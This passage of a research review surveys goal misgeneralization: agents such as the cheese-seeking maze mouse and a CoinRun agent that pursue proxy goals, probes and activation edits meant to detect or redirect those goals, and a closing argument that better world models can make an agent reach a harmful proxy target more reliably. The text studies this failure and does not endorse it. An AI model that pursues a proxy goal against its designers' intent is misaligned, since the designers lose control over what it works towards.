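This is close to what an investigator would need to identify a mistaken belief. If correcting a prediction also corrects the plan, the prediction was probably at fault. If the agent keeps heading for the wrong place, the investigator has more reason to suspect its goal. But only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake, and the researchers measured changes in a decoded plan rather than in the car's driving. Some failures also look like missing knowledge. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the relevant car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash.

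Someone who plays a game badly may be choosing sensible actions for the way they think the controls work. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred such beliefs from how people acted in tasks with known goals, then used the beliefs to infer what people wanted in new tasks. With only one known goal, the method could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expected every action to lead straight to the goal. To prevent this, the researchers tried using several known goals and assuming that people expected only outcomes that were really possible, both separately and together. The method usually struggled to recover the right beliefs when it had no known goals. To use it on an agent with a suspected proxy goal, an investigator would therefore first need a task in which the agent's goal isn't in doubt.

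### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether an irrelevant object could distract GPT-OSS-20B from its assigned goal. They first added a locked door and a key to the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door but left the key. In the prompt, they described the key as something that can unlock doors and still instructed the model to take as few steps as possible, so it had no reason to detour for the key.

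The model nevertheless picked up the key in 17% of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and about 97% of its moves were optimal. Of the remaining moves, 75% were towards the key.

In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would take each route about half the time. The researchers don't report how often the model took the same route when there was no key, so part of the difference could be a preference for the route itself. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

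Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles the Keys and Chests agent, which collected more keys than it could use. But the cause here is a conjecture, because nobody controlled what the model learned about keys during training.

A detour towards the key could have several explanations, and each predicts something different about the model's internals.

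| Explanation | What an investigator would find | What should stop the detour |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken belief about where things are | A map with the goal in the wrong place | Correcting the map |
| A mistaken belief about what keys do | A correct map, but a prediction that the model needs the key | Correcting the prediction |
| A wrong goal | A correct map and correct predictions | Removing the key or changing the goal |
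| A failure to use what it knows | A correct map and correct predictions | Making the model use its knowledge when it chooses |

The decoded maps could identify only the first of these. They represent the environment's state, so they don't show what the model expects to happen when it picks up a key. An investigator who found a correct map and concluded that the model had the wrong goal could be overlooking a mistake in its world model.

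The last explanation is plausible for this model. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B on a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. It describes three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately.

They also tried to measure how far the model's choices depart from its own beliefs and preferences. Their "belief-action gap" for a chosen action *a* is

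R = max_*a′* Σ_*s* q̂(*s*) g(T(*s*, *a′*)) − Σ_*s* q̂(*s*) g(T(*s*, *a*)),

where q̂(*s*) is the probability that the probes assign to state *s*, T(*s*, *a*) is the state that the action leads to, and g is an estimate of how much the model values that state. The gap is zero when the model picks the best action according to its decoded beliefs and estimated values.

Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its apparent beliefs and values. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between them was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But its decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, with the probes' accuracy at finding its exact position in the grid on unfamiliar states falling from 34.8% to 13.1%.

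The weak point is g, which Okcu and colleagues estimated from the model's own actions using inverse reinforcement learning. Their estimate correctly predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. A large gap could therefore mean that the model ignored what it knew, or that the researchers misjudged what it valued. They acknowledge that they can't identify the cause of any particular failure from their measurements.

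### Probes and proxy goals

None of these studies gave an agent a proxy goal and then used a probe to predict what the agent would do. The Sokoban and driving researchers looked for plans and predictions in agents trained on the intended task. Arghal and colleagues found that an agent was drawn towards a key that wasn't its assigned goal, but they trained their map probes on grids without keys, and the probes had no label for a key.

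Researchers could combine the two experiments by training a probe that also recognizes keys, decoding the model's map before its first move, and predicting which runs will include a detour. If the maps were equally accurate in runs with and without detours, the model's knowledge of the grid would not explain why it went for the key.

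## What was found inside a maze agent with a misgeneralized goal

The closest thing to such an experiment is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It studies a network already known to have misgeneralized its goal, one of the cheese-seeking mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Mini and colleagues looked for the network's goals first in its behaviour and then in its activations.

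During this mouse's training, the cheese lay at a random spot in the top right-hand 5-by-5 region of each maze. In the tests, it could be anywhere in the maze. The network controlling the mouse has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. In the tests, the mouse sometimes heads for the top right instead of the cheese, sometimes goes to the cheese, and occasionally ends up somewhere else.

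### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top right-hand corner start out the same and then split. Mini and colleagues call the square where they split the decision square. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside its training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right just as often.

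A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. Removing the first distance lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The team's original blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), shows the mouse making a four-square detour in one maze for cheese near the corner. In another maze, it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese that is farther from the corner. So "head for the corner, but take any cheese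 close to the path" doesn't describe its behavior well.

The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only the number of steps should matter to an efficient mouse. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close in the picture, even if walls make the walk long. This effect is the least secure of the three. In 12 sibling networks, trained with larger or smaller cheese regions, greater values of the other two distances always discouraged the mouse from going to the cheese, but straight-line distance had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

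Mini and colleagues take these results as evidence that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows. They had expected something like this from shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent a collection of goals that become active in different circumstances. Their interpretation also fits the training task, in which reaching the top right-hand region earned nothing unless the mouse then found the cheese. Training therefore favoured both heading for that region and seeking the cheese.

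The regression did not use the network's activations. It needed thousands of runs in distinguishing situations, where the mouse's behavior had already shown its preferences. It can predict what this mouse will do in a new maze, but nobody could have used it to predict the failure before the cheese was first moved.

### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the picture of the maze has become 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose high activations moved with it.

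To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make it act as if its cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place.

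The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a small amount of other information. A second experiment, which included a control, measured the average change in action probabilities across all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

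The cheese's position mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But the difference was small, and weaker than Mini and colleagues would expect if those channels carried only the cheese's position. They suspect they picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general. Averaging over every square also hides large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

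### Redirecting the mouse

The researchers also set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation, as if the cheese were there.

This worked best for places near the path to the top right-hand corner. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that edits to about 11 activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but had not calculated the rates.

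For a more careful measurement, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how readily the mouse would walk straight to each square of the maze. Their score for a path of *t* steps is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/*t*),

where p₁ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct first step, and so on. It is an average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are modest figures. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would have a 2.6% chance of walking a ten-step path without a single wrong move or pause, although it could recover from a mistake and still arrive.

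Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also get information about the cheese through routes other than the 11 channels.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also tried steering the mouse with whole sets of activations. They recorded the activations at this layer with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. The difference is the "cheese vector":

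*v* = *h*(with cheese) − *h*(without cheese).

If a layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be the difference, (1, 1). The researchers subtracted the same vector at every step. At the starting square, this necessarily gives the activations for the maze without cheese. It is not guaranteed to work once the mouse has moved, but across 100 mazes it greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead only made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

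Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the mouse. Adding it would then have no effect, because the mouse already detects the cheese. In support of this, subtracting the vector often produced exactly the same behaviour as removing the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese positions were within about two squares of each other. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour.

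The researchers computed the "top-right vector" from a different pair of mazes. They took a maze whose extreme top right corner was walled off, opened a path to that corner, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the new maze's. Adding the resulting vector to the activations drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Combining the two vectors produced a mouse that ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

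Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. But the two mazes have different walls, so the vector may instead carry the information that the corner is open. Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, reports that the vector often transfers between mazes, but that one from a small maze can send the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. This fits the second reading. A small maze fills only part of the picture, so its top right-hand corner may well lie near the middle of the picture, and the vector may mark that spot.

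### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

A reader of the blog post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is counts as redirecting its motivation, since a motivation must consist of simple mechanical parts. They added that different cheese channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

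The reader's case is stronger, at least for predicting misgeneralization. The mouse treats a false cheese much like a real one. It sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes ignores it, and is more likely to ignore it when the cheese is far from the route to the corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. The channels hold a state representation that the rest of the network uses to choose where to go, but they don't show how much the cheese will affect that choice.

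The channels also help little in predicting the choice. They track the cheese's position, which is visible in the maze and was already included in the regression. An investigator needs the rule the agent uses to weigh the cheese against the corner, and Mini and colleagues did not find it.

Later work also found that maze agents had information about the cheese that often didn't affect their moves. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) describes probes that could detect whether cheese was present from every layer of a maze network, although the cheese influenced the mouse's moves only when it was nearby. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. With cheese in the bottom left, the map highlighted the cheese faintly, but the mouse's most likely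 move was to the right, with a probability of 69%.

Trim and Grayston tested whether the corner was a stop on the way to the cheese by placing the mouse there. The probability that it then moved towards the cheese was below 10%. These tests used single mazes, so they are weak evidence on their own. Trim and Grayston also saw no channel devoted to the cheese in the layers they inspected, but Mini and colleagues found information about the cheese in 11 places, so a visual search can easily miss it.

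### Signals that change their meaning

The part of the network just before the choice is more revealing. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a blog post about the same mouse, first compares two mazes that differ by one wall. The mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in the first maze and right in the second. Channel 121 of the last convolutional layer, the last layer whose activations are still arranged in a grid like an image, differed most between the two. Its activations added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second.

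The author then collected 2,000 mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and the channel's total was above 30. The cheese was in its training region in 1,000 of them and elsewhere in the other 1,000.

| When channel 121 is high | Cheese in its training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The way to the cheese is up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| The way to the corner is up | 0.5% | 60.9% |
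| The mouse goes up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

In the training region, a high total almost always means that the cheese is up. Elsewhere, it more often means that the corner is up, but the mouse still goes up. Channel 73 behaves nearly the same way for "right". The author notes that decision squares tend to be farther from the cheese in the second group, which may exaggerate the contrast.

A probe can do well on mazes like those it was trained on and still be mislabeled. Suppose an investigator had used training mazes to build a probe for "the cheese is up" and tested it on other mazes of the same kind. If the probe relied on channel 121, it would have looked excellent at high activations but been wrong most of the time in the second group, where it was needed. The training mazes rarely distinguish the direction of the cheese from the direction the mouse is about to take, so the investigator would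 have been guessing which of the two the channel represents.

To check that the channel influences the mouse, the author set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%, which is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. The author chose mazes where going up is rarely useful, and the same edit would presumably do harm where the cheese is at the top, so it isn't a repair. Many channels push in various directions, and the author's hypothesis is that the last layers add up the pushes and the mouse follows the strongest one. It remains unexplained why some channels push towards the corner.

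### What CoinRun agents represent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun agent before anyone had shown that such agents ignore the coin. It grouped the activations of one layer into features and measured how each affected the critic's estimate of future reward. It found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

The researchers tested this analysis by editing the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. As with the cheese channels, the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

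Coins appeared to raise the critic's estimate. In one frame, the network apparently mistook a yellowish background shape for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. A reader of this analysis in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that the agent's goal was to get the coin.

That conclusion would have been wrong. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the published agent in levels where the coin had moved, and it ignored the coin. The critic also generally no longer assigned value to the coin. Coins no longer had their own feature and instead appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

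Jacob Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned the analysis of its features. The new levels came from a slightly different version of the game. The researchers had also used those levels to choose which features to display, so a weakened coin feature might not have been displayed. It is therefore uncertain what happened to the coin feature inside the network.

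Hilton and colleagues also found that features are easier to interpret in agents trained on more varied levels. On average, two researchers judged 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, but they are a reason to expect little from *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares the internal features of five CoinRun agents trained on only 10 levels.

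In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a CoinRun agent may not represent the coin at all. They trained a second policy on levels where the coin had been moved, to decide at each step whether the agent or an expert should choose the action. One version of this policy received the game image, and the other received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer.

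| Input to the second policy | Calls the expert when a coin is present | Calls the expert when no coin is present |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The version with the picture had learned to respond to the coin. The other tended to call for help near ledges, where coins often were, and its calls did not seem to depend on the coin's location. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations don't capture the coin. Their evidence is indirect, because they trained no probe and a policy may fail to use information it has. They also examined only one layer, close to the output, so information about the coin could have been present in an earlier layer and lost by then. Hilton and colleagues found such information in an earlier layer of their own agent.

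Their training plausibly explains the difference between the mouse and the CoinRun agent. The cheese moved around within a 5-by-5 region, so the mouse had to locate it to earn its reward. The coin was always against the end wall, so an agent could collect it without detecting it. Turner's results for the sibling mice fit this explanation. Subtracting the cheese vector worked at least to some extent on every network except the one trained with the cheese always exactly in the corner, which never went out of its way for cheese even without the subtraction.

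## What predicts which goal an agent learns

If where the cheese and the coin were placed in training shaped what the two agents later pursued, someone who knows how an agent was trained might be able to predict its goal without examining its network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young used a list of the objects an agent had learned to reach to predict which objects it would pursue in new mazes.

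### The preferences of 298 agents

Brown and Young's agents move through 8-by-8 mazes, which they receive as images 128 pixels wide. During training, each maze contains a red, blue or black goal object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. An agent gains 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained for 3 million steps on one object, such as a red cross. Others did the same and then trained for another 3 million steps on a second object. This produced 108 agents. The researchers added 190 more from training sequences that could also include a distractor, an extra object with no effect on the reward.

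They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. The test objects included one new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

An agent trained on a red cross might have to choose between a blue cross and a red plus. Neither choice is wrong, because training never specified whether colour or shape mattered. But a designer who cared about only colour or only shape would want to know which the agent had learned to pursue.

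Nothing in the training required these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means the agent chooses A 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly identified the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

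The consistent ranking is fairly good evidence that the agents were pursuing objects and not just repeating movements, because the objects appear in random places and a habit of going up and right would not produce it. However, most objects scored below reaching nothing. The agents usually did not pursue them, which could reflect indifference or a loss of skill.

### Strong features and old goals

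Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but how much each mattered depended on the object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Brown and Young call the strength of a feature's effect its salience. Crosses were the most salient feature and black was the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

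Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end, although it had received no reward for either feature for 3 million steps. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents. An agent can therefore learn the intended goal in its last stage of training and still keep an older one that can no longer be detected from its reward.

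When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than one trained only on the red cross. In some of these sequences, the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new object. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably only when the goals shared a feature.

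### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young combined these observations in a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with 10 numbers and simulates how training would change them.

1. Describe each object by a list of features, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for each of the other eight features.
2. Represent the agent by 10 numbers, *w*, and calculate the value of an object as *v* = φ · S*w*. The matrix S specifies how strongly each feature responds to training and how much learning about one feature affects the others.
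3. Convert values into choices. Reaching nothing has a value of 0, so the probability of choosing object *a* over object *b* or nothing is e^(*v_a*) / (e^(*v_a*) + e^(*v_b*) + 1).
4. Simulate each stage of training by adjusting *w* in 100 steps, each of which increases the objective J = *p* + τ*h*(*p*). Here *p* is the predicted probability that the agent reaches the goal object. The second stage starts from the *w* that the first one produced.
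5. Choose S, τ and the starting value of *w* so that the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. These 57 numbers are the same for all 298 agents.

In the objective, *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is the entropy, which is largest when *p* is one half. This term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Without a distractor, J stops increasing when the goal object's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ of 0.698 gives a value of 1.43, or an 81% chance of reaching the object.

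The fitted numbers reproduce the difference between the cross and the diamond. They predict that the agent trained on a red cross has a 57% chance of choosing a blue cross and a 12% chance of choosing a red plus, while the agent trained on a red diamond has a 23% chance of choosing a blue diamond and a 48% chance of choosing a red plus.

An old goal interferes with learning a new one. An agent that starts from scratch has to raise the value of a red cross from −1.38 to 1.43. Training on a red diamond first raises it to −0.04, because both objects are red. Training on the red cross then has to raise the value only about half as much, so it adds only about half as much value to crosses. Old preferences persist because each stage of training changes *w* only in the direction that raises the value of its own goal object.

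### Predicting new kinds of training

The table shows each method's average error, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities exactly match the observed ones. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted each method to simpler training sequences and tested it on a kind not used in the fitting.

| Method | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
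|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method works well by these measures. Any method that adds a value for colour to a value for shape has an error of at least 0.125 on the full data, even if it fits each agent separately. Latent policy gradients closes 89% of the gap between the error from equal probabilities and that minimum. Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, while leaving out only the order makes them slightly worse. Brown and Young acknowledge that their method may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

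It correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A coin flip would get 50%. The figure falls to 79.03% when the researchers ignore episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Ignoring them can't change which object is ahead, so the lower figure must come from counting different pairs. It presumably includes more pairs where the agent rarely reached either object, because a small difference became a large percentage and the pair no longer counted as a near-tie. The Elo test also ignores these episodes, so 79.03% is probably the fairer figure to compare with its 89.73%.

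In the literature on agents, this comes closest to naming a goal first and testing it afterwards. But to fit their 57 numbers, Brown and Young needed the choices of many similar agents in situations that distinguish between possible goals. A designer with one expensive agent and no similar ones to test could not use the method as it stands.

None of the 57 numbers describes walls, routes or the effects of moving. Training history and the salience of each feature were enough to predict most preferences without any measure of how well the agents modelled the maze. A world model could still matter. All the agents had the same network and learned in the same kind of maze, so they probably knew similar things about getting around, and the experiment probably can't show how differences in that knowledge would affect their preferences.

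### The same training with another seed

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so their data don't directly show how much of a preference was due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the same training many times, changing only the seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The researchers started from the experiment in which an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. They used 5-by-5 mazes with no dead ends and redrew the objects so that the agent could always see them. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Because agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to another, the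 researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Of the first 100 agents, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and were just as quick. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. Someone who watched only one of these agents could have concluded that such networks generalize by colour or, equally, by shape.

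Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to how computers store pictures. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. On a black background, the grid it learns to use determines what it can detect later.

| Grid the agent uses | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
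|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Invisible | Visible |
| Green | Invisible | Visible | Visible |

An agent that uses the green grid will choose the yellow gem over a red line because it can't detect the line. This choice looks like a preference for colour. If the line is green, the same agent can detect both objects and may choose the line for its shape. Which grid an agent uses is arbitrary, and about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as preferred a green line to a red one.

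If this account is right, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), though the researchers had expected a closer relationship. One agent, Agent-8894, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. Perhaps it had learned both colour and shape.

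Another result is harder to reconcile with the account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red grid. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. Both are visible in the red grid, where the yellow line looks just like the training line, so under this account the agents should have chosen the line. About half pursued the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

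They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one that remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when each of the two lines was visible in only one grid. If one training run in 512 produces a preference like Agent-439's, a designer who trains and tests ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

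These results are strong evidence that competence alone doesn't determine the goal, since equally quick agents learned different goals from the same training. But the mazes were very easy. An agent can cross a 5-by-5 maze that has no dead ends while knowing little about walls, so agents with equal scores might still have known different things.

### How chance decides between equal goals

A simple model shows how a small accident can have a lasting effect. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from an AI safety research group, considers an agent that chooses between a few options. In each training step, the score behind option *i* changes in proportion to

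π_i (r_i − r̄),

where π_i is the probability of choosing the option, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the agent's average reward. Suppose that two options earn the same high reward, and that the agent initially chooses the first 6% of the time and the second 3% of the time. The first option's score then rises twice as fast, which widens its lead, and it eventually dominates. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that the ratio between two such options keeps growing.

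Even if both start at the same probability, the agent will try one more often by chance, and training will then reinforce it. Geodesic extends the model to motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The simulated runs had indistinguishable training curves, but which motive dominated depended on the motives' starting proportions. The post presents the model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that large language models learn this way. The model is a plausible explanation for the maze agents, but changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the levels, so nobody knows which mattered more.

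Seeds have similar effects outside mazes. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), a study of how language models learn grammatical rules, found that training loss and accuracy on familiar data were consistent across seeds. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between rules during training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that training can make a trait more common in a language model without rewarding the trait itself, if it tends to occur in the answers that training reinforces. The paper's formula closely matched the measured changes. But it uses the model's probabilities from before and after each training step, so it can't forecast a training run from its starting point.

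### Salience as environment knowledge

Agents usually followed shape over colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but colour over shape in the original test with the gem and the red line. Both studies used small mazes that the agents saw as pictures, but with different networks and objects. There is no reason to expect the same features to be most salient to every agent, let alone to agents that work with text.

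Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, offer a general explanation for such differences. They distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the right answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the correct label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it more, even if the square was more reliable. An object's size in pixels can therefore influence which feature a network uses.

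Researchers can measure a feature's availability before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, applied linear probes to untrained image classifiers and found that colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on pictures in which two features indicated the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, matching the probe results. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training.

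This supports a different reading of the maze results, in which a gap in the agent's environment knowledge would predict its goal. An agent's environment knowledge includes its state representation, and so includes which features it represents. An agent that uses only the green grid has no information about where a red line is, so a probe for the red line in a later layer of its network should fail. An investigator could infer from that failure that the agent will go to the gem.

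The prediction is less certain when the agent represents both features. The mouse's network contained information about the cheese but still often sent the mouse to the corner. An agent may likewise detect both a colour and a shape but mostly pursue one of them. In either case, the prediction relies on which objects the agent can tell apart, not on a world model in the stricter sense, which predicts the results of actions.

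The closest direct test of whether a network's internals predict how it generalizes comes from classifiers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. The string "())(" satisfies only the first.

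All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the two rules gave different answers, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, depending on the number of layers, the training settings and the random seed. The researchers looked for attention heads, components that control which parts of the input a network draws on, that tracked parentheses closed too early. Networks with heads that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

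Disabling the heads showed that some of them worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the network would follow it. An activation intervention can therefore show that a component doesn't cause a behaviour even when the component predicts it.

These networks only classify strings, so they have no goal and no world model to examine. But the same procedure could work for maze agents. Brown and Young have released their code and data, so other researchers could train agents the same way, probe them for colours and shapes in ordinary training mazes, and check whether the results predict which objects the agents choose.

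## Whether a better world model makes the failure more effective

An agent needs some knowledge of how its environment works to reach its goal, whatever determines that goal. Ngo and colleagues conclude from this that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, a better transition model helps it plan towards the wrong goal, so work that normally improves generalization may be useless or even harmful.

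The argument is clearest for an agent whose engineers can improve its world model without changing its goals. Ngo and colleagues also offer it as intuition about model-free agents, but nobody has shown that knowledge and goals can be separated so neatly in those agents.

### A ten-move route

Suppose an agent has to make ten correct moves in a row to reach a harmful proxy target. If it gets each move right 80% of the time, it reaches the target in 11% of runs (0.8¹⁰). If a better world model raises its reliability to 99% per move, it reaches the target in 90% of runs.

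These numbers are hypothetical. They assume that every move is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent, that a single mistake ruins the run, and that the agent keeps the same target as its world model improves. The result depends heavily on the assumption that one mistake ruins the run. If a wrong move only wasted a turn and the agent had 15 turns, the less reliable agent would reach its target in 94% of runs, and a better world model would hardly matter.

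More arrivals also don't always mean more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the agent arrives and *v* the value to the designers of its arriving at the proxy target. The intended target is worth 1 to them, and any run that ends elsewhere is worth 0. If a perfect agent could reach either target every time, then

regret for the proxy goal = 1 − *p*,

regret for the intended goal = 1 − *pv*.

As reliability rises from 80% to 99%, regret for the proxy goal falls from 0.89 to 0.10, but regret for the intended goal can rise or fall.

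| Value of the proxy target to the designers | Intended-goal regret at 80% per move | Intended-goal regret at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmful) | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| 0 (useless) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (partly useful) | 0.95 | 0.55 |

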